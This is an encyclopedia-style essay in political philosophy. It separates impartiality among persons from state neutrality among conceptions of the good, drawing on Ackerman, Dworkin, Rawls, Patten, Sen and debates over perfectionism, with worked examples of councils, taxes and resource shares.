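# Impartiality among persons and neutrality among conceptions of the good

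## Two separate demands: equal weight for persons, no ranking of ways of life

Impartiality among persons and neutrality among conceptions of the good are two standards that political philosophers apply to governments and other arrangements that bind many people. An arrangement is impartial among persons if it gives each person the same weight, so that swapping who is who changes nothing. It is neutral among conceptions of the good if it does not rank the ways of life people believe in or favour any of them. Liberal thinkers have often defended the two standards together, and they are easy to confuse.

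The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman combined the two demands in a single rule, which he called Neutrality, in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980). He imagines a society where anyone may ask the holders of power to justify it, and the holders have to answer. A power-holder may not claim that his own conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, or that, "regardless of his conception of the good, he is intrinsically superior" to any fellow citizen.

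A person can violate one of these demands without violating the other. Suppose a bishop who governs a town closes the theatre because he thinks a devout life is better than a theatregoer's. He ranks ways of life, but he may sincerely think himself a worse man than any theatregoer. A baron who takes half the water from the common well because he is a baron gives himself more weight than others, but he may have no opinion about how people should live.

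Richard Tuck, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, pointed out that both clauses have a strong and a weak reading, and that Ackerman uses both. On the strong reading, no conception of the good is better than another and no person is superior to another, so claims of superiority can't be reasons for anything. On the weak reading, some conceptions may well be better, but that doesn't entitle anyone to power over the people who hold worse ones. The weak reading requires much less of a believer. A mayor can be certain that her religion is the true one and still leave it out of her reasons for closing a theatre.

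### The right and the good

A conception of the good is a person's or group's view of what makes a life, or the world, worthwhile. The term is central to the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. *Conception of the good* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) quotes a late definition of his, "an ordered family of final ends and aims" that specifies what a person takes to be of value in human life. Final ends are things a person wants for their own sake. Their order matters because they can conflict, and a violinist with small children has to know whether the music or the children come first. A conception of the good is usually part of a wider religious or philosophical doctrine, which explains why these ends are worth having.

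Questions about the good concern what is worth wanting and doing, such as whether an evening of music is better than an evening of silence. Questions about the right concern what people owe one another and which claims they may press, such as whether a neighbour may play the drums at midnight. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) separates the two by who has to settle them. Each person works out his own good by reflection, whereas a group must decide together, once and for all, what will count among its members as just and unjust. Rawls also puts the right first, in that principles of justice set the limits within which people may pursue their good.

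Rawls finds those principles through the original position, an imagined choice of common rules by people who do not know their class, their talents or their own conception of the good. He argues that whatever they agree on is fair, because none of them can shape the rules to favour themselves.

Neutrality among conceptions of the good is a principle of right, because it is a rule about how people with rival views of the good must treat one another. Anyone who defends it has therefore taken a side in an argument about justice.

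### What Dworkin said Ackerman missed

The liberal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reviewed Ackerman's book in The New York Review of Books in January 1983 and thought its arguments poor. He accused Ackerman of missing the distinction between neutrality about the good life and neutrality about the good society or justice, not of confusing persons with ways of life. Liberals want politics to be neutral among conceptions of the good life, so the claim that a religious life is better or worse than a secular one cannot count in favour of a law. But they are not neutral about what a good society would be like, and still less among principles of justice, because liberalism is itself a controversial theory of justice.

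One of Ackerman's imaginary dialogues illustrates the problem. Two settlers on an empty planet, Manic and Depressive, start with equal shares. Manic works hard, builds a fortune and wants to leave it to his son. Depressive's son asks why he should not have the equal start that Manic once had, and Manic falls silent. Dworkin objects that Manic has a good reply. He can say, as opponents of estate taxes do, that people have a right to dispose of what they have fairly earned. That reply may be mistaken, but it does not assert that Manic or his son is superior to anyone, or that their way of life is, so Ackerman's rule cannot exclude it. Depressive's son would have to argue that no such right exists, which is an argument about justice.

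Ackerman also tries to derive equal shares from a sentence that any citizen may say to any other: "I am at least as good as you are." Dworkin finds two possible meanings in it. The first is a political principle that nobody's supposed superiority, in person or in ideals, can justify an arrangement. This only restates the neutrality rule, which excludes certain arguments for inequality but provides none for equality. The second is the speaker's judgment that his own ideals are as sound as the listener's. The listener can disagree with that judgment. Neutrality forbids him to demand a larger share because his ideals are better, but he may still believe that they are.

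Dworkin seems right about this, and the point applies beyond Ackerman's book. A ban on ranking ways of life doesn't determine how much weight each person should have, so that has to be settled on other grounds.

### What each demand requires

The word "impartial" means little until one specifies among whom and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) takes this point from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who defines an agent as impartial towards a group in some respect if the agent's actions in that respect don't depend on which members gain or lose. A professor with five children can be impartial among the children in the care she gives them and impartial among job candidates on a hiring committee. These are different practices, because merit decides between the candidates but has no place in how she cares for her children. Impartiality is also not moral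 in itself, since a murderer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be impartial about their occupations.

Impartiality among persons covers everyone an arrangement affects and requires that it give each of them equal weight. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the idea its best-known form: from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than any other's.

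People can be given equal weight and still be treated differently. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a judge who gives every defendant a year in jail, guilty or innocent, does not treat them as equals, even though the treatment is identical. William Godwin gave a harder case in 1793. Fire traps Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid, and a rescuer can save only one. Godwin would save the archbishop, because Fénelon is about to write a book that will benefit thousands. Many readers find this repellent. But Godwin gives the archbishop no extra credit for being who he is, and if the chambermaid had been about to write the book, her claim would have been as strong as his. Whether Godwin treats the two as equals is disputed, but his example shows that a preference for one person can rest on equal concern for everybody.

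Neutrality among conceptions of the good has a different origin from impartiality among persons. *Liberal neutrality on the good* (Arneson 2003) describes how its defenders see it as a generalisation of religious toleration. The state takes no side between creeds and, by extension, none in any controversy over what makes a life valuable. Philosophers disagree about whether neutrality restricts a government's reasons, the effects of its policies or the help it gives.

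Someone can accept that everyone counts equally and still see no reason to be neutral among ways of life. Thomas Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, imagines a critic who takes this position. The critic asks why he should live under principles that he would choose if he had forgotten his own religion. He thinks true justice might consist in giving everyone the best possible chance of salvation. That policy would leave nobody out and count nobody's soul for more than another's, but it would be far from neutral among conceptions of the good. Nagel is on the liberal side, but he concedes that the case for setting aside conceptions of the good is much less obvious than the case for ignoring race, sex or class, and that it needs a special explanation.

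### Four councils

If the demands are independent, all four combinations should be possible, and a local council is enough to produce them.

Suppose first that every resident has one vote, and that the council owns a field. The council adopts a policy that Alan Patten describes in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). It used to keep team sports off the field, and now lets any group sign up to play whichever team sport it likes. There may be many softball players and too few cricketers for a game. The council still meets both demands, because residents have equal votes and both groups of players have the same rights to the field.

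The council would violate both demands if it gave landowners two votes each because it thought their interests mattered more than tenants', and reserved the field for one church because it thought that church's teaching was true. It could then correct either fault without correcting the other. For example, it could take away the landowners' extra votes and still reserve the field for the church.

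The second repair produces a council that tolerates every creed but is partial among persons. If the council gave landowners extra votes because it expected them to vote more wisely, for the benefit of tenants as well, it would distribute votes unequally but might still be impartial in its concern for people's interests, rather as Godwin was. As things stand, it is partial in both respects. It can be partial in this way without any view about how people should live, since a landowner gets the second vote whether he is a monk or a gambler.

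John Locke's social contract is a historical parallel to this council. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, Locke's parties begin with equal political rights but know their own wealth, sex and race. Locke supposes that most of them would agree to give up those rights for the benefits of political society, and he regards the resulting constitutional monarchy, in which only propertied white men vote and hold office, as legitimate. The parties can reach this outcome without anyone arguing that a propertied man's way of life is better.

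The remaining council gives residents equal votes but favours one sport. In Patten's example, some citizens want their local authority to build an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxation. The authority provides nothing comparable for other pursuits and has no plans to, and the players will not pay the money back through fees or tickets. When residents who dislike lacrosse complain, its supporters reply that the facility is for everyone. Patten accepts that this is correct, at least formally. The policy benefits an activity rather than particular people, since any citizen can enjoy the facility by taking up the game. If two residents changed places, the policy would treat each of them exactly as before.

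(A landowner might try the same defence, on the ground that anyone may buy land. It does not work as well for him. The lacrosse player and the resident who stays at home have the same right of entry and the same say in what the council does next. The landowner and the tenant do not have the same say, and that inequality is the very thing in question.)

Patten nevertheless thinks the facility unfair. He starts from Rawls's principle that when justice does not require a public good, each citizen's taxes for it should be in proportion to the benefit he or she receives. Otherwise some people are using the state to make others pay for their hobbies. Someone might reply that the others are free to share the hobby, so Patten adds that people have an interest, which he calls self-determination, in pursuing the conception of the good they actually hold. A resident who lives for choral singing could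 perhaps learn to love lacrosse, but in the meantime her taxes advance somebody else's idea of a good life and leave her less money for singing.

A variation shows why Patten needs the second step. If the authority built nothing, but put a special tax on lacrosse and spent the proceeds on schools, Rawls's principle would not rule this out, because schools are not an optional extra. The tax would still look unfair, and "nobody has to play lacrosse" is no better a defence than "anybody can play lacrosse" was. Patten's explanation for both cases is that the policy singles out a pursuit that some people value and others do not, whereas an income tax reduces everyone's means, whatever they want to do with them. He treats this as a weighty reason against such policies, but one that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

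Patten's complaint is about fairness to people, but it proves that the lacrosse council was never impartial among persons only if giving people equal weight includes giving equal room to whatever they already care about. The council's supporters can reject that premise without counting anybody for less. They can hold that each resident has a good life at stake, that every resident's stake is equally important, and that the singer would be better off playing lacrosse.

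## What neutrality among conceptions of the good can mean

The lacrosse council's supporters and critics may both want the state to be neutral and still disagree, because "neutral" can refer to several standards. Patten sorts these standards by whether they apply to the state's intentions, the policy it adopts because of them, or the policy's effects.

### Four definitions

Two standards of neutrality concern a state's intentions. Neutrality of aim forbids a state from adopting a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. Neutrality of justification forbids policies whose fundamental reason is a judgment about how valuable a particular conception is. Patten bases the distinction on Arneson's *Neutrality and Utility* (1990), which uses the term "procedure" where Patten uses "justification".

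A government might try to enlarge the biggest church because it expects a country with one faith to have fewer riots. This policy violates neutrality of aim, since the government wants that church to grow, but its fundamental reason is public peace, which implies nothing about the merits of the church's teaching. Patten's *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy* discusses the reverse case, which comes from Chiara Cordelli. A state treats all conceptions of the good alike and isn't trying to help any of them, but its reason for doing so is theological.

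Neutrality of effects does not depend on motives. A policy violates it if, compared with some appropriate baseline, the policy makes one conception more or less successful than its rivals and the state does nothing to offset the difference. A conception becomes more successful if it gains followers or if its existing followers can live by it more easily, a distinction Patten adapts from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*.

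Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, concerns the policy itself. The state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others, where accommodating a conception means giving it something likely to help it succeed. Patten compares the state to a philanthropist funding two worthy projects, who could give each whatever would make them roughly equally successful, or give each the same sum. Neutrality of treatment resembles the second rule, because it equalises what the state puts in and lets the results differ.

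### Three test cases

Suppose legislators establish a state church. They don't know whether its doctrine is true, but most citizens belong to it, and the legislators expect its support to give the government more authority and make order easier to keep. The policy satisfies both standards of intention. The legislators want order, and their plan relies on the standing the church already has without requiring it to gain more. Their reason also includes no judgment about religion. Yet an official church is a plain example of state favouritism. The policy violates neutrality of effects if, as seems likely, the church gains at the expense of other faiths. It violates neutrality of treatment whether or not the church gains, because the state has given one religion a privilege and withheld it from the rest.

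Suppose a state taxes the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and the goods that a rival needs at 25%. On purchases of 1,000 before tax, followers of the first pay 150 and followers of the second pay 250. If the finance ministry chose the rates only to raise revenue, they violate neither standard of intention. Whether the tax is neutral in its effects depends on which effects are measured. If nobody changes their way of life because of it, both conceptions keep their followers, but the tax adds more to the cost of living by the second. The tax is not neutral in treatment because the rates differ, and we can judge this without forecasting either effect.

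The council's field is the opposite case. It is open to any team, but it helps the many softball players far more than the cricketers, who are too few for a game. The council did not intend to promote softball and had no opinion about its merits. The policy still violates neutrality of effects, at least when effects are measured by how easy each sport is to pursue. To comply, the council would have to bring cricket up to softball's level or softball down to cricket's. The policy satisfies neutrality of treatment because both groups received the same right.

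| Standard | State church for public order | Taxes of 15% and 25%, for revenue | Field open to any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of aim | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Neutrality of justification | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Neutrality of effects | Fails if the church gains on its rivals | Fails on ease of pursuit; may pass on number of followers | Fails on ease of pursuit |
| Neutrality of treatment | Fails | Fails | Passes |

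Patten concludes that defenders of the older standards face a dilemma, because neutrality of intentions permits the state church, while neutrality of effects rules out the state church and nearly everything else a government does. Basic liberties make it harder for boring ways of life to survive, because their members can leave. A fair distribution of income makes it harder for people with expensive tastes to live as they like. Here Patten follows Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) and Arneson's later *Liberal neutrality on the good*. Liberals don't think they owe compensation to people who lose out in these ways, so they can't believe in neutrality of effects.

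### Whether neutrality of treatment escapes the dilemma

Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, thinks the dilemma is less serious than Patten does. If neutrality of justification permits too much, that shows only that it isn't sufficient. A state could still need reasons that people of every faith can accept, and equal treatment of religions could be one of those reasons, to be weighed against social peace. Patten (2015), in *Equal Recognition*, replies that theorists may use "neutrality" this way, but will then need another word for the difference between a state that favours some religions and a state that tries not to. Patten seems right, because members of the other faiths still have a complaint about the official church even after learning that the legislators had no religious motive.

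Lister's point about effects is harder to answer. An effect is always a difference from some alternative. Laws against assault help the weak more than the strong if the alternative is lawlessness, but nobody thinks this comparison matters. So a defender of neutrality of effects can choose a baseline that already includes the basic liberties, and freedom of speech then no longer violates neutrality. Patten also needs a baseline, and he compares policies with a situation in which people have their basic liberties and a fair distribution of resources. He allows that someone might specify a version of neutrality of effects that coincides with neutrality of treatment, and says the remaining disagreement would be about labels.

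Denise Réaume suggests another repair, treating equal effects as a presumption that gives way when equalising them would burden other people too much. Patten tested this idea while writing his book on cultural rights but gave it up, partly because of the case of a racist who wants public services in an all-white setting. On Réaume's view, the state has some reason to accommodate the racist, but weightier reasons override it. Patten thinks the racist has no claim to accommodation in the first place.

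His other reason comes from the US Supreme Court case Hobby Lobby, in which a company's religious owners objected to being legally required to provide contraception coverage. Justice Alito suggested that the government could pay for the coverage out of general taxation. This would relieve the owners of a real burden and cost each taxpayer next to nothing, so a presumption in favour of equal effects might support the proposal. Patten objects that the company would escape its fair share of a common cost.

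Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a rival standard, under which neutrality depends on what the state would have done if the groups' positions had been reversed. A state that establishes one religion for the sake of stability is neutral on this test, provided it would have established a different one had that worked better. Patten doubts that this is neutrality. He asks whether a football referee is neutral if he favours the losing team to make the match more exciting, but would have done the same for the other team had it been losing.

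Neutrality of treatment also has gaps. It does not rule out Cordelli's state that treats everyone alike on theological grounds. Cordelli also imagines a state that favours one religion only in its symbols, without affecting anybody's opportunities. Patten used to think of such symbols as a kind of tax on outsiders, who have to put up with a message of exclusion. He now thinks Cordelli's example calls for a further principle, something like fair access to the state's symbolic resources.

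Still, neutrality of treatment gives the intuitive answer in all three test cases. It requires a measure of help that doesn't depend on results. That measure is easy to find for the tax, where it is the rate, and for the field, where it is the right of entry. For other areas, Patten describes three strategies. The state can stay out and apply the same general rules to everyone, as when it separates church and state or leaves the supply of goods to the market. It can provide things that almost every conception has a use for, such as a fire service that protects a synagogue as it would any other building. Or it can help several conceptions, each in its own way, so that a town that builds a skateboard park would also do its best to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts.

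Equal sums of money do not always help equally. Lister changes the philanthropist's choice to one between two school associations that want to pay for extracurricular activities. One is in a rich neighbourhood, where parents can easily raise the money themselves, and the other is in a poor neighbourhood, where they cannot. Giving both the same amount would treat them identically, but perhaps not equally, and Lister thinks one needs a theory of justice to say which equalities matter.

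Patten largely accepts this dependence. His standard is part of resourcism, roughly the view that justice requires giving people fair shares of resources and holding them responsible for the aims they pursue with those resources. He says that the standard and resourcism succeed or fail together. Anyone who thinks justice should equalise how well people succeed in their aims will want the council to do more for the cricketers. So neutrality of treatment escapes the dilemma only for people who already accept a particular theory of fair shares.

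### Equal shares for conceptions or for persons

The phrase "equally accommodating of rival conceptions" leaves open whether the state should give equal shares to conceptions or to persons. Suppose 90 people follow one conception of the good, 10 follow another, and the state has 100 to spend on the two. If it gives each conception 50, each member of the large group gets about 0.56 and each member of the small group gets 5, nine times as much. If it gives each person an equal share, everybody gets 1, and the groups receive 90 and 10.

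Equal shares per conception don't rank any way of life above another, but a person counts for less the more people share her conception. The shares also depend heavily on where we draw the line between conceptions. If the 90 split over doctrine into two groups of 45, there are three conceptions and each receives 33.3. The 90 now get about 67 between them, up from 50, and each of the 10 drops from 5 to 3.3, although nobody has moved between the 90 and the 10. With equal shares per person, the split would not change anyone's share.

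Some of what Patten writes suggests the first rule. In *Equal Recognition* he insists that the state owes neutral treatment to conceptions of the good themselves. But he derives that duty from what the state owes to the people who hold them, and when numbers come up he bases each group's share on how many people it has. In one of his examples, a group starts to worship on Tuesdays and asks the state to update its rules about days off. He says they may ask for an accommodation that reflects their numbers, but if they insisted on more they would be asking others to subsidise an expensive taste.

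Patten is most explicit about languages, holding that a state should devote the same resources per speaker to services in each language. Helder De Schutter prefers equal services, where the state offers the same level of service in each official language however many people speak it. De Schutter ridicules the per-speaker rule with the example of a multilingual sign outside the European Parliament. Slovene speakers make up 0.5% of the European Union's population, so the rule seems to imply that someone should cover the Slovenian name 99.5% of the time. Patten answers that the name can stay up all the time if the Slovene speakers' fair share of resources is enough to pay for it.

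Patten thinks the two rules diverge only where a service becomes cheaper per person as more people use it. Primary schools and basic health care may cost about the same per head once a group passes a minimum size, but universities and specialised medicine do not, and he thinks it would be hard to justify providing the full range of services in German for Belgium's small German-speaking population. In the example with a budget of 100, if the smallest workable school costs 20, the group of 10 can't afford one out of a share of 10 but could easily do so out of 50.

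Patten doesn't apply the per-head rule strictly. He agrees with Réaume that once a state offers a service in a minority language, the quality should match the majority's, even if this costs more per person. He defends the exception partly by counting speakers over a larger area. French speakers are about a quarter of Canada's population, so he thinks it reasonable to guarantee them services anywhere in the country where local numbers pass some minimum. He also allows for a separate aim of preserving languages. These additions make the rule more generous to minorities, but what a minority receives then depends heavily on the area over which the state counts.

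De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*, also reads Patten as requiring equal value per head, and asks which people should be counted. A skateboard park costs about $360,000 and serves a town of 25,000. If 15,000 residents play some sport and 1,000 of them skateboard, each skateboarder receives $360, and matching this for the other 14,000 would cost $5.04 million. Patten's examples limit the comparison to other sports. A birdwatcher who doesn't care about sport would then help to pay for the squash courts and get nothing, though she has as much interest in pursuing her conception of the good as the squash players have in pursuing theirs. Extending the offer to 9,000 residents with other interests would add $3.24 million. In De Vries's example, the remaining 1,000 hold views that no one thinks the state should support. A town could spread these sums over many years, but it would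 still have to decide whether to include residents like the birdwatcher.

Some goods can't be divided. De Vries imagines a state that can afford either an art museum or an opera house, both equally good for tourism, in a country with three million art lovers and one million opera lovers. De Vries would hold a lottery in which the museum has a 75% chance and the opera house 25%, arguing that even odds would give some citizens' interests no weight. Equality per person can mean two things here. With the weighted lottery, every citizen adds the same amount to the chances of the building they prefer, but an art lover is three times as likely as an opera lover to get their wish. With even odds, everyone has the same one-in-two chance, but the extra two million art lovers make no difference to the odds.

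### Neutrality that rests on other values

Critics have often objected that neutrality is impossible in principle, because anyone who defends it has to appeal to some value that people with other values can reject. Nagel, for instance, argued that Rawls's original position is biased towards individualism. The objection is serious for a theory that derives everything else from neutrality. Patten calls such a theory an "upstream" view, and he instead treats neutrality as downstream, meaning that it follows from other values.

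People and states are often neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has decided to stay out. The framers of a constitution might protect speech regardless of its content because they believe open debate brings out the truth.

John Stuart Mill's liberalism may have this structure. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Charles Larmore's reading, on which Mill's principles about when the law may interfere are neutral among ways of life, but their justification is not, because it relies on the value of individuality. Larmore regards this as a weakness, since people can reasonably dispute that value, and he and Rawls look for a defence of neutrality that avoids controversial values. Patten doesn't try to avoid them. He starts from the claim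 that everyone should have a fair opportunity for self-determination, the interest he appealed to against the lacrosse facility. He needs a separate argument to show how fairness leads from there to neutrality, but if it succeeds, it doesn't matter that his starting point is distinctly liberal.

A drawback of this reply is that neutrality then protects only the conceptions that its underlying values protect. Patten thinks the state has no reason to be neutral towards a conception that is hostile to other people's self-determination. A sect that wanted the law to punish anyone who left it would be an example. Patten says that a follower who demanded neutral treatment for such a conception would contradict himself, since he would be claiming an opportunity that he wants the state to deny to others. But this contradiction applies only to people who make that demand. A theocrat who thinks that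 the true faith should rule, and who has never asked for neutrality, is consistent, even though neutrality does not protect his conception.

A religious order whose members give up their own choices for life, but leave everybody else alone, is a less clear case. Patten excludes conceptions that "reject the value of self-determination", and these words seem to cover the order. But his argument for the exclusion concerns other people's opportunities, which the order doesn't threaten.

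He also denies protection to any conception with so little value that its followers would be better off failing to live by it, even if they had nothing better to replace it with. He calls this a small concession to perfectionism, the view that the state may promote ways of life because they are better. The exception may apply to very few conceptions, but to apply it officials have to decide which ways of life are worthless, and neutrality of justification forbids that kind of judgment.

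Lister further objects that if the value underlying neutrality need not be neutral, a perfectionist can substitute a different one, such as a fair opportunity to flourish according to the correct conception of the good. A state that began from that value might subsidise the arts as a matter of justice and still refuse to favour hockey over basketball. Patten can't dismiss this starting point for being controversial, since his own is controversial too, so he has to show that his is better.

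## Whether equal consideration of persons requires neutrality

Lister's perfectionist wants everyone to have a fair opportunity to flourish and, like most neutralists, holds that every citizen's life matters equally. Many neutralists think this belief alone rules out perfectionism. Whether it does depends on what equal consideration of persons involves.

### Counting everyone for one

The best-known formula for equal consideration is Jeremy Bentham's dictum, reported by John Stuart Mill, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill used it to explain the greatest happiness principle, which he thought meaningless unless one person's happiness counts exactly as much as another's. According to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009), commentators usually read the dictum as a reminder to legislators to include everyone's interests in the calculation. On that reading, it doesn't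 protect people whose interests are outweighed by those of others.

Mill wrote that equal amounts of happiness count equally, but "with the proper allowance made for kind". He believed that some kinds of pleasure, such as those of the intellect, are worth more than others. So he could give a duke's enjoyment of poetry the same weight as a docker's and still rank poetry above skittles for both.

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer applies equal consideration to interests in general, so that like interests count equally, whoever has them. He imagines a rescuer with two doses of morphine after an earthquake, who finds one victim in agony with a crushed leg and another in slight pain with a gashed thigh. Giving each victim one dose would be equal treatment, but Singer would give both to the first, because even the second dose would relieve more pain there than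 it would for the other victim. The principle does not determine which interests are alike, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether a believer's interest in keeping the Sabbath is comparable to a surfer's interest in having Saturdays free.

Dworkin drew a related distinction, between equal treatment and treatment as an equal, in The New York Review of Books in February 1976. He was discussing DeFunis, whom a law school had rejected under a policy that favoured minority applicants. Equal treatment means an equal share of some benefit or burden, as when every citizen has one vote. Treatment as an equal means receiving the same concern and respect as anyone else. Dworkin imagined having two children with the same disease, which was killing one and making the other uncomfortable, and only one dose of the drug. Tossing a coin for it would not show equal concern. He concluded that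 treatment as an equal is the fundamental right, and that people have a right to equal shares only where equal concern requires them. On this view, DeFunis had no right to a place, but he had a right that the school take his interests as seriously as anyone else's when it chose its admission standards. The school could do that and still decide that the community's gain outweighed his loss.

A reader objected, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, that giving the medicine to the child who needs it most is merely rational and has nothing to do with equality. But it is rational only for a parent who cares about both children. A parent who cared only about the child who needs it less would have no reason to give it to the other. The reader also complained that the idea of treating everyone's interests equally "fully and sympathetically" has no content. This complaint is harder to dismiss,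 because equal concern is compatible with many different distributions.

### Sen's question

In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) compares several of these distributions. He imagines two people who must divide a fixed income, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given amount. By utility he means happiness or the satisfaction of desires.

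For example, suppose there is an income of 100 to divide, the able-bodied person's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled person's utility is half the square root of hers.

| What the rule equalises | Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Their utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 and 8.9 |
| Income | 50 | 50 | 3.5 and 7.1 |
| Total utility | 80 | 20 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

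Marginal utility is the utility a person would gain from one more unit of income. Utilitarians equalise it because, if it were higher for one person, moving income to that person would raise total utility. All three rules are impartial between the two people, because if the other person had the disability instead, their incomes would swap.

Sen is dissatisfied with all three rules for deciding how much a disabled person should receive. The utilitarian rule makes her doubly worse off, because she gets less utility from her income and also receives less of it. Rawls would look at primary goods (rights, opportunities, income and other things that any rational person presumably wants) and would give her neither more nor less because of her disability. Sen thinks this overlooks what goods do for different people. Equal total utility serves her better, but only as long as she is unhappy. If she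 has a cheerful temperament, or expects a reward in the afterlife, she may be as happy as anyone and lose her claim to extra help. Sen would therefore equalise basic capabilities, such as the ability to move about.

Even opponents of redistribution want people to be equal in some respect. Bernard Williams, discussing a later book by Sen in the London Review of Books, observes that libertarians believe everyone has an equal right to exert themselves in the market and not be taxed. The philosopher Richard Hare thought that giving equal weight to equal interests would lead to utilitarianism. Sen replies that when people differ, it is far from clear that this principle concerns only marginal utility rather than also how well off people are overall.

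A perfectionist state can also equalise something, for example by giving all its citizens the same opportunity for artistic achievement or for salvation. To exclude such a state, neutralists need an argument that goes beyond equality.

### The argument from equal respect

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The state owes all its citizens equal respect.
2. If the state favours a way of life because it thinks that way of life better, it treats people who live differently as lesser citizens.
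3. So the state must not favour a way of life because it thinks that way of life better.

The conclusion is a version of neutrality of justification. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out legislators establishing a church purely to keep order.

In "Liberalism" (1978), Dworkin argues that because citizens differ about what gives value to life, a government doesn't treat them as equals if it prefers one conception to another, whether because officials think it superior or because more people hold it. He also describes a rival view, on which treating people as equals means treating each of them as a good or truly wise person would wish to be treated. On that view, a government needs a theory of the good life to know what equal treatment involves. Dworkin therefore offers neutrality as the best interpretation of an idea of equality that he shares with his opponents, rather than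 as a conclusion derived from it.

He also denies that liberalism rests on scepticism. Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, similarly defines neutralism as a rule that applies however sound or unsound people's views may be, so a neutralist of this kind can be certain that opera is better than darts. Brian Barry, by contrast, argues for neutrality on the grounds that every conception of the good is uncertain.

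*Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) explains that, on Larmore's view, people deserve equal respect because they can all work out their own conceptions of the good. Reasonable people who use this ability reach different conclusions. Larmore thinks that when people disagree but have to solve a problem together, they should reason from beliefs they still share. If one side uses its power to impose its answer instead of continuing the conversation, it treats the others' ability to reason as unimportant. This would be disrespectful even if the stronger side thought highly of how the others lived.

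### Worse lives and lesser people

The second premise is the weak point in Dworkin's version. A doctor who advises every patient against smoking believes that smoking makes their lives worse, but she doesn't believe that smokers matter less than other people. She advises them because their health matters as much as anyone's, and it would be more insulting if she decided that smokers weren't worth the trouble.

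Perfectionists think a state can have the same attitude. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, quotes Raz's view that the state should encourage what is good and valuable and discourage what is worthless and bad. A state that follows Raz may care equally that each citizen has a good life and regret any wasted life equally. George Sher holds that promoting the good is as legitimate for governments as for private individuals. Steven Wall sees no reason for politics to ignore our best understanding of human flourishing.

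Dworkin's discussion of DeFunis supports the perfectionists. A law school that selects for intelligence ranks some applicants below others, and the people it rejects may feel insulted. Dworkin denies that their feelings make the policy unjust. The school treats them as equals if it gives their loss full weight when it chooses the policy. A ministry that funds concerts but not darts tournaments can offer the same defence, provided it gives the darts players' interests full weight.

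A neutralist might object that people's deepest commitments are harder to separate from them than a smoking habit is. If the state declares convent life inferior, a nun may take this as a judgment on her. But she probably thinks a life without prayer is inferior, and she can think so without looking down on neighbours who live one.

The second premise is more convincing where a law about a way of life also affects people's standing in society. Patten's example is a state that lets opposite-sex but not same-sex couples marry. He thinks this sends gay and lesbian citizens a disparaging message about their membership of the community, as well as making their lives harder. A grant to an opera house doesn't usually send darts players any such message. So the premise is true of some policies, but an argument against all perfectionist policies works only if the premise is true of all of them.

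Perfectionism can also explain part of neutrality's appeal without the second premise. Wall has argued that when citizens follow several good ways of life, and reason can't rank them, a state that aims to promote the good should be neutral among them. This would protect hockey players from a state that favoured basketball, but it would not protect a way of life that was worse than the others.

### Advice, coercion and public money

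Neutralists can reply that the state is not much like a doctor. A patient can ignore the doctor's advice or find another doctor, but a citizen who ignores the law faces fines or prison. If the doctor locked her patients in a room until they gave up smoking, they could reasonably complain of disrespect, even if she was right that they should quit.

This suggests a narrower premise, that the state fails to respect people when it forces them to live by values they could reasonably reject. According to *Justice and human good*, theorists often derive neutrality from this ideal of legitimacy by arguing that people can reasonably reject any controversial conception of the good. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, credits Gerald Gaus with a clearer account of how respect for persons justifies neutrality than most neutralists give, but defends moderate perfectionism.

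The narrower premise is more plausible than the original. Raz himself thinks that coercion expresses disrespect and attacks people's autonomy, so he would not have the state imprison people merely for living badly. But the premise needs further defence, because people also disagree reasonably about justice. Manic and Depressive can't settle whether there is a right to inherit, and the state will enforce one answer or the other. Patten points to a relevant difference. A state can refrain from promoting good lives, and needs no official opinion about opera, but it can't refrain from many of its other activities, such as maintaining some law of property.

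An objection to coercion doesn't obviously apply to grants, prizes or publicity. Raz emphasises that much of what perfectionists want from the state is non-coercive, such as honours for artists. Similarly, Ohlstrom, in *Individuell autonomi och den aktiva staten*, rules out non-neutral restrictions on liberty itself but allows non-neutral policies about the things that make liberty worth having. On this view a state could pay for a library of good novels but not ban bad ones.

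Neutralists answer that the money for the library comes from compulsory taxes. This is true, but nobody has to read the novels, and such taxes also fund public spending that neutralists accept. Arneson avoids the problem by supposing that the state receives a windfall and can subsidize opera at no cost to taxpayers. Anyone who still objects to the subsidy must be objecting to something other than compulsory taxation.

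Matthew Kramer compares a state that tries to improve its citizens to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live more properly. Nobody has to eat the fudge, but how the neighbours live is none of her business. Tahzib replies that this begs the question against perfectionists who think the state has a duty to promote good lives, because on their view citizens' lives are the state's business. That seems right. Kramer's comparison captures why people may resent even a generous attempt to improve them, but it can't show that the attempt is wrong unless we already think the state has no such duty.

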